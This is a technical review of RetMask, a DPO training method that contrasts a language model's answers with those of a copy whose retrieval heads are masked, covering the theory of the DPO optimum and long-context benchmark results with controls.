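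Ma and Okazaki think these failures all occur because the model loses track of something it has to maintain, whether a name, a format or a line of reasoning. Their example of lost reasoning is a multiple-choice question on which the ablated model contradicts itself. They report that dropped names appeared only when they masked retrieval heads. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three selected examples out of hundreds of thousands, and they give no frequencies. They could easily search all the answers for the names in each prompt and count how often each of the three models leaves one out.

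Such a count would also help settle whether the errors are realistic. RHIO's intact 7B model left about one sentence in five unsupported, so it had many faithfulness errors to unlearn. Given a short chat prompt, an intact Llama-3.1 probably gets the company's name right nearly every time. RetMask relies on the assumption that errors the intact model would rarely make on short prompts resemble those it makes on long ones, and reading answers to short prompts can't confirm this.

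### Misplaced boxes

Tests with images are cleaner because a computer can check an answer's form separately from its content. Park and colleagues gave models a picture and a description of one object in it, and asked for the coordinates of a box around that object. An answer was correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half the area they covered together. They masked the 20 heads that attended most strongly to the right region while the model wrote its answer. These visual retrieval heads make up 1.7% to 2.6% of all heads, depending on the model.

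Average accuracy over three related benchmarks fell by up to 80 percentage points. The table shows accuracy (%) on one of them, RefCOCO.

| Model | No heads masked | 20 random heads | 20 visual retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.1 |

Park and colleagues separated Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failures into misplaced boxes and answers that a program couldn't read as a box. Unreadable answers remained rare. The ablated model still usually wrote four coordinates in the correct format, but the coordinates were wrong. This is much better evidence for fluent, specific errors than a few chosen examples, though it covers only one model and a very simple output format.

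The same heads matter for other visual tasks. Masking them lowered scores by 9 to 41 points on seven benchmarks that include counting, spatial reasoning and mathematics problems with pictures. Masking random heads had effects ranging from a 4.6-point loss to a 3.4-point gain. In one example, a model correctly described a utility bike as purple, but with the heads masked it replied that the bike was not clearly visible. Park and colleagues take these results as evidence that the heads find whatever object the text refers to, which all seven benchmarks require to some extent. Every benchmark includes pictures, so the results can't show whether the masked models also got worse at handling plain text.

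The random-head control has some weaknesses. On Toloka, a benchmark with 1,705 examples, masking 20 random heads lowered InternVL3.5's accuracy from 67.0% to 61.3%, so masking random heads is not always harmless. The visual retrieval heads are also close together. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all 20 of those found with RefCOCO lie within six neighbouring layers out of 28. Removing 20 heads from a few layers might do more harm than removing 20 from all over the model, whatever the heads do. A stricter control would draw the random heads from the same layers. This clustering seems unlikely to account for a fall of nearly 80 points, but it could matter for the smaller effects.

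### Mathematics and repetition

Other results suggest wider damage. When Ma and Okazaki masked more than 60 retrieval heads, Llama-3.1's score on MATH-500 fell from 53% to below 10%.

Lower mathematics scores don't necessarily mean general damage, because a model that writes out its working has to keep retrieving information from the question. Wu and colleagues read typical mistakes on reasoning tasks and found that the ablated model had become "blind" to important information in the question and made something up instead. Ablating random heads as a control would show how much of the loss is general, but Ma and Okazaki don't describe such a control for MATH-500.

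The repetition in Qwen3's answers to the Guru problems, which masking made worse, is harder to connect with retrieval. This is a realistic error, since intact reasoning models often get stuck in loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) recounts that looping became less severe as training data improved and models grew, then became severe again with reasoning models. It attributes this to training on texts full of backtracking and second thoughts, which make it easy to loop. Masking therefore seems to worsen a weakness that Qwen3 already had.

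It is unclear why masking heads that copy makes Qwen3 loop, since a loop is itself a kind of copying and masking them might be expected to reduce repetition. Perhaps a model that can't reliably look up what it has already worked out has to work it out again. Or perhaps any sufficiently disruptive change makes this model loop. Comparing how often it loops with these heads masked and with random heads masked would help to decide between these explanations, but Ma and Okazaki give no frequencies for either.

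When the rejected answer loops, the training pair contrasts a normal answer with a repetitive and often much longer one, so the model may learn mainly to stop sooner or repeat itself less. Ma and Okazaki left Qwen3's reasoning on for the chat prompts that supply their main Qwen3 data, and they don't report how many of those answers loop.

Inspecting the ablated model's answers can catch unsuitable pairs, such as those whose rejected answers are incoherent or endlessly repetitive, and with proper controls it can link particular errors to particular heads. Inspection can't be used to predict how much a model will gain from training on the pairs. Masking visual retrieval heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, but when Park and colleagues trained a model to prefer its own boxes to those of the ablated copy, accuracy rose by an average of only 0.78 points. A large drop under masking means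 the model depends heavily on the masked heads, which may already work about as well as they can.

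## What the training objective rewards, in theory

Reading an ablated model's answers shows where it differs from the intact model. How a model changes when it trains on those differences is partly a mathematical question, and under ideal conditions it has an exact answer. For a given prompt, let $P(y)$ be the probability that the intact model gives answer $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the ablated model gives it. If the chosen answers come from $P$, the rejected ones come from $Q$, and the intact model is the reference policy, then the DPO loss is lowest for the model

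$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; P(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{w}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all answers gives the probabilities. Compared with the intact model, this ideal model shifts probability towards answers that ablation makes rarer and away from those it makes more common.

### Deriving the optimum

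Imagine that someone shuffles a pair and asks a judge which answer, $a$ or $b$, the intact model wrote. Either the intact model wrote $a$ and the ablated model wrote $b$, which has probability $P(a)Q(b)$, or it was the other way round, which has probability $P(b)Q(a)$. The probability that the intact model wrote $a$ is therefore

$$\frac{P(a)\,Q(b)}{P(a)\,Q(b)+P(b)\,Q(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)} - \log\frac{P(b)}{Q(b)}\right)$$

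Even a judge who knew both models perfectly could do no better. That judge would need only $\log P/Q$ for each answer and would pick the answer with the higher value.

The DPO loss grades guesses of the same kind. The model in training implicitly guesses that $a$ is the chosen answer with probability $\sigma(\beta[\Delta(a)-\Delta(b)])$, and the loss is the usual logarithmic penalty for such guesses. On average, that penalty is lowest when the guess equals the true probability, which requires

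$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} + c$$

with the same constant $c$ for every answer to the prompt. Solving for $\pi^*$ gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(P/Q)^{1/\beta}$, up to rescaling, and putting $P$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives the formula at the start.

This derivation assumes unlimited pairs for every prompt and a model flexible enough to give each answer exactly the probability the formula requires. It also assumes that the two models have the same support, meaning each can write any answer the other can. Otherwise, the ratio would be zero or infinite for some answers. Language models give every token some probability, so this condition holds in principle, but sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens would violate it.

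Ma and Okazaki leave the theory of their method to future work, but other researchers have published a more general version of the result. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) let the chosen and rejected answers come from any two distributions, drawn independently. They prove that the optimum is the reference policy times $r^{1/\beta}$, where $r$ is the ratio of the chosen distribution to the rejected one. Unlike Rafailov and colleagues, they don't need to assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. With ablation pairs, the judge's formula above already has the Bradley–Terry form because of how developers make the pairs. Ordinary preference data may not have that form, and for the general case *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds no closed-form optimum for DPO, only a condition that the optimum must satisfy. *Preference Optimization by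 Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) also treats preference training as fitting a ratio of probabilities, and recovers a generalised DPO loss as a special case.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, work backwards from a target. They assume that the chosen answers come from the reference policy and work out where the rejected answers should come from if training is to produce a particular model $\pi^*$. The solution is the same equation rearranged:

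$$Q(y) \;\propto\; P(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

They tested this on an artificial model that was only a list of probabilities. They picked a target distribution, computed the matching distribution for the rejected answers, sampled pairs and trained the model on them. DPO converged to the target and came closer to it than four other preference losses did. So the formula works where its assumptions hold, though a language model is a much harder case.

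There is another way to see what the optimum involves. Pan and colleagues show that the same model also solves an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is $\log P/Q$. When the intact model is the reference policy, that problem amounts to minimising

$$(1+\beta)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,P] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,Q]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term holds the model close to the intact one, and the second pushes it away from the ablated one. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weights are 1.1 and 1, so the two forces nearly cancel and the optimum can lie a long way from both models.

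### An example with four answers

Suppose a prompt contains several passages and a question, and the model can respond in four ways. It can copy the correct answer, give a wrong answer from memory, copy something from the wrong passage, or write garbled text. The first columns of the table show made-up probabilities for the two models, and the last three show the ideal model's probabilities for different values of $\beta$.

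| Answer | Intact $P$ | Ablated $Q$ | $P/Q$ | $w=1$ ($\beta=1$) | $w=5$ ($\beta=0.2$) | $w=10$ ($\beta=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct copy | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Wrong answer from memory | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.10 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Copy from the wrong passage | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Garbled text | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

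At $w = 1$ the ideal model is better than the intact one. It gives the correct copy 66% of the time instead of 50%, and the wrong answer from memory becomes much rarer. But the copy from the wrong passage also becomes more likely, and it overtakes the correct copy when $w$ reaches about 6.6. At $w = 10$ the ideal model is worse than the intact one, because it copies from the wrong passage 65% of the time.

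Both kinds of copying depend on the ablated heads, and in this example the wrong kind depends on them slightly more. The objective rewards any behavior that depends on the ablated component, whether or not it is correct. The numbers here are invented, but Wu and colleagues did see intact models copy from the wrong passage. By the same logic, if developers ablated a component responsible for a bad habit, this training would strengthen the habit.

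A $w$ of 10 is not unusual. Pan and colleagues put the common range of $\beta$ at 0.03 to 0.1, which corresponds to a $w$ between 10 and 33. If RetMask used Hugging Face's default $\beta$ of 0.1, its $w$ was 10.

General damage to the ablated model can have little effect on the ideal model. Suppose a heavier ablation makes the ablated model write garbled text 62.5% of the time and halves the probability of each of the other answers. At $w = 1$ the ideal model still gives 0.66, 0.10 and 0.24 to the first three answers, because their ratios have all doubled. Pan and colleagues similarly explain that two sets of rejected answers can have nearly the same effect if they differ only in answers that are rare among the chosen ones. With limited data, however, garbled answers waste training pairs, and in this example they would appear in more than 60% of them.

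### Improving on the chosen answers

The example also bears on whether a model can learn to give better answers than those it trains on. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect answers much better than the chosen ones, and find that the quality of the rejected answers has little effect. In one experiment, they paired the best available answers to a set of chat prompts with rejected answers of four quality levels. The trained models scored between 33.6 and 36.5 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation. When they instead always used the worst answers as the rejected ones and varied the chosen answers, the scores ranged from 25.8 to 36.5. The model scored 12.7 before training.

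This may not count against ablation, even though ablation changes only the rejected answers. Pan and colleagues took their answers from existing datasets and other models, so their model could improve by imitating better answers than its own. In RetMask the chosen answers are the intact model's own. Imitating them perfectly would leave the model unchanged, so in theory any improvement has to come from the contrast with the rejected answers. The column for $w = 1$ shows that the formula allows such an improvement if ablation lowers the probability of good answers more than that of bad ones.

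Won and colleagues' equation shows how precise an ideal ablation would have to be. Suppose developers want a model that gives the four answers above with probabilities 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected answers should come from a model that gives the correct copy about 46% of the time, just below the intact model's 50%, and copies from the wrong passage slightly more often than the intact model does. Switching off retrieval heads does far more damage and probably makes both kinds of copying rarer. Developers who ablate heads choose $Q$ first, and the optimum follows from that choice.

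### The ablated model as reference policy

Developers could instead use the ablated model as the reference policy. Putting $Q$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; Q(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} = P(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta - 1}$$

The form is the same as before, but $w$ is smaller by one. With $\beta = 1$, $w$ is zero and the optimum is the intact model, so a model that starts as the intact model has nothing to learn. With $\beta$ above 1, the optimum lies between the ablated and intact models. With $\beta = 0.1$, $w$ is 9, and in the example the copy from the wrong passage gets 0.61 instead of 0.65. So the pull towards the ablated model is a serious drawback when $\beta$ is large but hardly affects the optimum when $\beta$ is small.

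Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use this arrangement in their method, SPIN. The chosen answers are human-annotated demonstrations. The current model writes the rejected answers and serves as the reference policy, and after each round the newly trained model takes over both roles. Chen and colleagues prove that the objective reaches its global optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, which makes the ratio 1 for every answer and removes the contrast.

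SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of public benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas further supervised training on the same dataset left the model no better or made it worse. The demonstrations gave SPIN a better target than the model's own answers. If developers started SPIN from an ablated model and used the intact model's answers as demonstrations, the training would aim to repair the ablated model. RetMask has no target better than the intact model, so it can improve on that model only by overshooting it, which is what a positive $w$ does.

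### The link to contrastive decoding

Taking logarithms of the optimum gives

$$\log \pi^*(y) = (1+w)\log P(y) - w \log Q(y) + \text{constant}$$

Contrastive decoding combines two models in nearly the same way, but during text generation instead of training. In *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), $P$ is a strong model, the expert, and $Q$ is a weak one, the amateur. The method scores each possible next token by $\log P/Q$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to removing background noise from a recording, because subtracting $\log Q$ from $\log P$ cancels generic patterns that the amateur has also learned. An ablated copy used as the amateur is unusually similar to the expert, so the subtraction should cancel almost everything except the effects of the missing heads.

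The ratio alone would favour strange tokens that the amateur almost never produces. Contrastive decoding therefore first discards any token whose probability under the expert is less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the most likely token's. The training optimum has no such filter. Its extra factor of $P$ lowers the ranking of unlikely answers, but this factor has less effect as $w$ grows. For very large $w$, the ranking is the same as in contrastive decoding without the filter.

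If the four answers in the example were single tokens, contrastive decoding with $\alpha = 0.1$ would pick the copy from the wrong passage, which has the highest ratio. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it would discard every token with a probability below 0.20, including that one, and pick the correct copy. The filter can therefore prevent this error only if developers set it strictly enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists among the method's drawbacks the need to tune $\alpha$, sensitivity to the choice of amateur, and the need to run two models for every text. Training on pairs avoids the last of these.

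The two methods also differ in scope. *Contrastive Decoding* defines its goal for whole texts but scores one token at a time, because optimising whole texts is intractable. DPO compares whole answers, and the log-ratio of an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so small differences add up. Suppose the intact model makes each token of an answer 5% more likely than the ablated model does. Over 495 tokens, the average length of the Llama answers in RetMask, the ratio for the whole answer is about 30 billion, and the optimum raises that ratio to the power $w$. At realistic answer lengths, nobody would want to use the optimal model, because it would put nearly all its probability on a few extreme answers.

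### Why training stops far short of the optimum

Ma and Okazaki's trained models still do about as well as the originals on most general tests, so they can't be anywhere near this extreme. One reason is that training makes few updates, and those are small. RetMask's peak learning rate is half the default in Hugging Face's current documentation.

The data are also limited. RetMask draws one pair for each prompt, so a typical answer appears only once, as either chosen or rejected, which is too little to estimate its ratio. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss on a single pair approaches its minimum if the model drives the probability of the rejected answer towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. Finite data therefore don't determine the ideal solution, and the result depends on how the model generalises from one prompt to another and on when training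 stops.

Stopping early may well be an advantage, because the early updates favour answers that are common as well as dependent on the ablated heads, and a capable model's common answers are usually good. At the start of training every pair has the same weight. If each answer had its own adjustable score (the logarithm of its probability before rescaling), the first update would change the scores in proportion to $P - Q$, not $\log P/Q$. In the example the differences are +0.30 for the correct copy, −0.20 for the wrong answer from memory, +0.10 for the copy from the wrong passage and −0.20 for garbled text. After rescaling, nearly all the probability lost by the answer from memory and the garbled text goes to the correct copy, and the copy from the wrong passage hardly gains. Following the gradient in small steps with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the probability of the correct copy above 0.9 before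 it eventually falls back to 0.35.

On average, this first update comes entirely from the rejected answers. The chosen answers are sampled from the model in its starting state, so the effects of raising the probability of each one cancel out.

In a real network, answers share billions of parameters instead of each having a separate score, so a change that strengthens copying may strengthen correct and incorrect copying together. In the extreme case, training could only make copying as a whole more or less likely. Correct and incorrect copies would then keep their original ratio of 10 to 3, and their probabilities could rise no further than 0.77 and 0.23. At those limits, the correct copy would be more likely than in the intact model, where its probability is 0.50, but the model would also copy from the wrong passage more often.

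Because a language model's answers share parameters, each update affects many answers at once, also including ones that never appear in the data. Pan and colleagues prove that training leaves the probability of those absent answers unchanged, which therefore can't be literally true of a language model. Cho and colleagues add that when the model makes both answers in a pair less likely, probability can move to answers outside the data.

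### What the loss leaves out

The ablated model affects the loss only through the text of its answers, so the loss contains no information about which component the developers ablated. Training would be identical if a different ablation, or a smaller model, produced the same answers. The trained model might lower the loss by strengthening its retrieval heads, by copying with other heads, or by changing how later layers use the heads' output. It might also learn some superficial difference, such as the typical length of an ablated answer.

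The ratio $P/Q$ also mixes the specific effects of the missing heads with general damage. Let $R$ be a copy of the model with the same number of random heads ablated. Then

$$\log\frac{P}{Q} = \log\frac{P}{R} + \log\frac{R}{Q}$$

The first term on the right reflects the damage from ablating any heads, and the second reflects the effect specific to retrieval heads. RetMask trains on their sum. In principle, developers could isolate the second term by using answers from $R$ as the chosen ones and keeping the intact model as the reference policy. The optimum would then be $P\,(R/Q)^w$, by Pan and colleagues' formula. But the chosen answers would be worse than the intact model's own, and Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that this could hurt the trained model's performance. In comparison runs, Ma and Okazaki use answers from models with other heads masked, but only as rejected answers.

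The optimum is also defined separately for each prompt, so the formula for one of RetMask's short prompts does not determine how the model will handle a document of 128,000 tokens. Any improvement on long prompts from training on short ones has to come through the parameters the model uses for both, and those parameters do not appear in the formula for the optimum.

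## Controlled training experiments on long texts

RetMask's training pairs are short. For Llama, a prompt and an answer together average about 560 tokens. Ma and Okazaki tested the trained models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, more than 200 times as long.

The main benchmark, HELMET, has seven groups of tasks. The model has to recall facts planted in artificial text, answer questions from retrieved passages, answer questions with citations, rank passages by relevance, learn a task from many examples in the prompt, answer questions about a long document, and summarise one. Testers can run each group at five input lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (8K to 128K). The overall score is the average of the seven group scores, each out of 100.

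### Llama-3.1 and the control runs

Every preference run trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the same chat prompts. Three control runs keep the intact model's answers as the chosen ones but take the rejected answers from a different source: the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a copy of the intact model with 40 non-retrieval heads ablated, or a copy with 40 randomly chosen heads ablated. In a fourth, the intact model writes both answers and Gemma-3-27B picks the better one. Ma and Okazaki also tried supervised training, in which the model imitates the chosen answers.

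| Training | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.03 | 54.14 | 52.42 | 51.65 | 46.40 |
| RetMask | 58.14 | 56.92 | 53.48 | 53.15 | 48.68 |
| Smaller model | 56.77 | 55.32 | 53.48 | 52.18 | 47.53 |
| Non-retrieval heads ablated | 56.45 | 55.55 | 53.19 | 52.14 | 47.19 |
| Random heads ablated | 56.67 | 55.95 | 53.14 | 52.30 | 47.04 |
| Judged pairs | 56.50 | 54.42 | 52.47 | 51.62 | 46.05 |
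| Supervised, chosen answers only | 53.51 | 50.90 | 49.08 | 44.73 | 37.34 |

At 128K, RetMask raised the score by 2.28 points. Using rejected answers from the smaller model raised it by 1.13, from the model without 40 non-retrieval heads by 0.79, and from the random-head copy by 0.64. Rejected answers from almost any weaker source therefore give 28% to 50% of the gain, and the other 1.15 to 1.64 points depend on ablating retrieval heads in particular. Averaged over the five lengths, RetMask gains 1.95 points and these three controls gain 0.78 to 0.93, so a little under half of the improvement does not depend on ablating retrieval heads.

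Ma and Okazaki write that RetMask performs best at every length. But at 32K it scores 53.48, the same as the smaller model, and leads the two head controls by only about 0.3 points.

Each score comes from a single training run, as Ma and Okazaki confirm, so there is no direct measure of how much a repeat would change it. The two head controls give a rough idea. A random choice of 40 heads out of 1,024 includes fewer than two of the retrieval heads on average, so these two runs are almost repeats of each other. Their scores differ by 0.05 to 0.40 points. RetMask leads the better of the two by 0.85 to 1.49 points at every length except 32K, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole lead. The lead may be slightly inflated, because Ma and Okazaki picked RetMask's threshold by its score on HELMET.

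Judged pairs did worst of the preference runs, gaining 0.47 points at 8K and losing 0.35 at 128K. Ma and Okazaki conclude that RetMask's improvement does not come simply from learning to prefer better answers. That conclusion is reasonable, but two samples from the same model may differ little in quality. If so, the judged pairs gave the model little to learn from.

Supervised training lowered scores, and the drop grew with length, from 2.5 points at 8K to 9.1 at 128K. Ma and Okazaki argue that the chosen answers teach the model almost nothing, since it can already write them. That would explain an unchanged score but not a drop. Training on hundreds of thousands of short texts may have damaged the model's handling of long ones, and supervised training has no reference policy to limit the drift. Ma and Okazaki list no separate settings for this run, so better tuning might have avoided some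 of the damage.

### Which tasks improved

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives Llama's score at 128K before training and the change after each kind of training.

| Task | Before | RetMask | Smaller model | Non-retrieval heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of planted facts | 95.13 | +0.31 | −0.94 | +1.56 | +1.25 |
| Questions on retrieved passages | 58.58 | +1.13 | +2.25 | +0.42 | +0.71 |
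| Answers with citations | 3.09 | +2.16 | +1.13 | +0.36 | +0.79 |
| Re-ranking | 13.73 | +4.43 | −0.29 | −2.35 | −2.94 |
| Learning from examples | 83.80 | +1.12 | −0.04 | +0.48 | −0.28 |
| Questions on a long document | 42.69 | +1.15 | +0.46 | −1.76 | −1.37 |
| Summarisation | 27.81 | +5.64 | +5.31 | +6.81 | +6.29 |

RetMask's largest gain is in summarisation, but this gain is not specific to retrieval heads, since ablating other heads helped even more. On the other six tasks, RetMask improves the model by 1.7 points on average, while the two head controls make it slightly worse, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. In these runs, the gain that does not depend on ablating retrieval heads is therefore mostly in summarisation, and the gain specific to retrieval heads is in the other tasks.

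Re-ranking accounts for about two thirds of RetMask's lead over the non-retrieval control. RetMask raised the re-ranking score from 13.73 to 18.16, while the control lowered it to 11.38. RetMask also raised the citation score from 3.09 to 5.25. These are gains of 32% and 70%, as Ma and Okazaki report, but both scores remained low. On planted facts, the task most like the needle test that identifies retrieval heads, RetMask gained almost nothing. The model already scored 95 before this training, so there was little room to improve.

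GPT-4o grades the answers on some of the tasks. In the pilot runs, which used word overlap instead, RetMask with the same threshold gained 1.50 points at 128K rather than 2.28. Some of the measured improvement therefore depends on how the answers are graded.

A second set of Llama runs, the nearest thing to a replication, used prompts from WildChat, which average 312 tokens, compared with 64 in the first set. RetMask scored 48.83 at 128K. The score was 47.30 with the smaller model, 47.34 with non-retrieval heads ablated, 47.23 with random heads ablated and 46.91 with judged pairs. RetMask led the non-retrieval control by 1.49 points, the same as before. Its citation score rose to 6.10 and its re-ranking score to 19.27, and both head controls again improved summaries and hurt re-ranking. The score for questions on a long document, which had risen with the first set of prompts, fell from 42.69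 to 41.87. For Llama, the improvements in citation and re-ranking are the best supported.

### Qwen3

Qwen3-8B gained less, and its controls are harder to interpret. In these runs, the smaller model was a 0.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and each ablated copy lacked 79 heads.

| Training | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.20 | 50.16 | 49.89 | 45.44 | 44.73 |
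| RetMask | 53.77 | 50.61 | 50.34 | 46.79 | 45.62 |
| Smaller model | 52.52 | 49.81 | 48.71 | 46.67 | 45.51 |
| Non-retrieval heads ablated | 53.02 | 50.28 | 48.67 | 46.79 | 45.48 |
| Random heads ablated | 49.99 | 47.02 | 45.75 | 43.85 | 45.86 |
| Judged pairs | 52.80 | 50.14 | 49.71 | 45.93 | 44.49 |

RetMask scored 0.45 to 1.35 points higher than the untrained model. Up to 32K, the controls mostly had no effect or made the model worse, so RetMask's gains there seem specific to ablating retrieval heads. At 64K, the non-retrieval control gained exactly as much as RetMask, and at 128K it gained 0.75 points, compared with 0.89 for RetMask.

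The random-head run scores about three points lower than the non-retrieval control at the first four lengths and higher at 128K. This is strange because a random choice of 79 heads would include only five or six retrieval heads on average, so the two runs should have similar scores. The random-head run is also the only one that scores better at 128K than at 64K.

The random-head control's score on Qwen3 at 128K is also inconsistent. Ma and Okazaki give 45.86 in the comparison of lengths and 45.37 in the breakdown by task, but the seven task scores average 44.89. Depending on which figure is right, the control scores 0.24 points above RetMask, 0.25 below it or 0.73 below it. Ma and 岡崎 print the same 45.86 and task scores. For every other Qwen3 run, the task scores average to the stated total, so the problem seems confined to this run. The three-point gaps may be ordinary variation between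 runs, in which case RetMask's gains on Qwen3 are too small to distinguish from that variation. If the gaps come from a mistake instead, Qwen3 has no usable random-head control.

The results by task are more encouraging. At 128K, the citation score rose from 12.26 to 14.74 and re-ranking from 15.13 to 17.06. Both final scores are the highest of any Qwen3 run in the comparison, although the smaller-model run came close on re-ranking, at 16.86. The same two tasks stood out with Llama.

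Ma and Okazaki also varied how much of Qwen3's reasoning went into the training answers. In one run they deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers, and in another they turned reasoning off when generating the pairs. Scores on five of the seven tasks were about the same as with full reasoning, or better, but scores on citation and re-ranking, where RetMask can help most, were much worse.

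The harder Guru problems gave a similar overall gain with fewer than a third as many pairs. At 128K, Qwen3's word-overlap score rose from 40.62 to 41.59 with RetMask and to 41.00 with random heads ablated, but fell to 40.54 with non-retrieval heads ablated. RetMask on the chat prompts had raised it to 41.34. Ma and Okazaki interpret Guru's small advantage as a sign that generating the data with reasoning turned on can help further. But they had turned reasoning off for Guru, so the result is better evidence about long answers or difficult problems than about reasoning mode.

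### Olmo-3

RetMask barely changed the scores of Olmo-3-7B-Think, which Ma and Okazaki tested only up to 64K tokens, the most it accepts.

| Training | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.53 | 45.83 | 42.41 | 35.07 |
| RetMask | 47.07 | 45.19 | 42.68 | 35.07 |
| Smaller model | 45.26 | 44.44 | 42.60 | 33.92 |
| Non-retrieval heads ablated | 45.54 | 44.65 | 42.95 | 34.22 |

RetMask raised the average score by 0.04 points, whereas the two controls lowered it by 0.9 and 0.6 points. Ma and Okazaki concluded that the method has little effect on Olmo-3 and suggested this is because Olmo-3 spreads retrieval over many attention heads.

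RetMask's average lead over the non-retrieval control is about 0.7 points on Olmo-3, compared with 0.6 on Qwen3 and 1.2 on Llama. On Olmo-3, however, RetMask does not improve on the untrained model. With one run per condition, differences this small could be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that the choice of heads matters for the other two models and not for Olmo-3.

### General benchmarks

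Training a model to work better with long documents could make it worse at other tasks. Ma and Okazaki checked for this with MT-Bench (conversation), GPQA (expert-level science questions), MATH-500, HumanEval (programming) and MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge). They report all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | MT-Bench | GPQA | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, before | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
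| Llama-3.1, after | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3, before | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3, after | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Olmo-3, before | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Olmo-3, after | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Qwen3 and Olmo-3 kept their general abilities after training with RetMask, while Llama got slightly worse on tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. Its largest drop, three points on HumanEval, is about five of that benchmark's 164 problems and could be chance. Ma and Okazaki say that RetMask leaves general abilities intact, which is a fair summary, but Llama had these small losses and also gained the most on long texts.

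The paper attributes the improvement on GPQA to better retrieval of intermediate results during reasoning. A simpler explanation for Llama is that training may just have made it better at giving its answer in the expected form, since GPQA questions have four options and the untrained model's score of 0.25 is what guessing would give. The general benchmarks also lack control runs. Training the model to prefer its own answers to a smaller model's might have raised the same scores, as it did in another group's experiment.

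### Would any weaker model do?

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if neither is better than what it already writes. One of the paper's experiments uses the same two models as Ma and Okazaki's smaller-model control, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered 50,000 prompts, always choosing the most likely next token. Geng and colleagues then trained the larger model in three ways and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks covering skills such as school mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following.

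| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| DPO, own answers preferred to the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, labels reversed | 63.2 |
| Supervised, own answers only | 62.7 |

Training the model to prefer its own answers raised its score by only 0.4 points, and about half of that came from instruction following. The reversed run, which swapped the labels, is a useful control that RetMask lacks. It lowered the score, so the gain can't be a side effect that any DPO training would have. Supervised training on the model's own answers also hurt performance here, but far less than it did on HELMET's long texts.

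In another experiment, this kind of training overshot by a wide margin. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. The theoretical optimum overshoots in the same way. Supervised training on the three-heading answers instead lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it near 5.9.

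The effect can be much larger when the starting model has had less post-training. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. It reached 63.4 after Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Training it instead on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which draws on much larger models and uses GPT-4o as a judge, brought it to 63.0. GPT-4o preferred the larger Qwen model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs.

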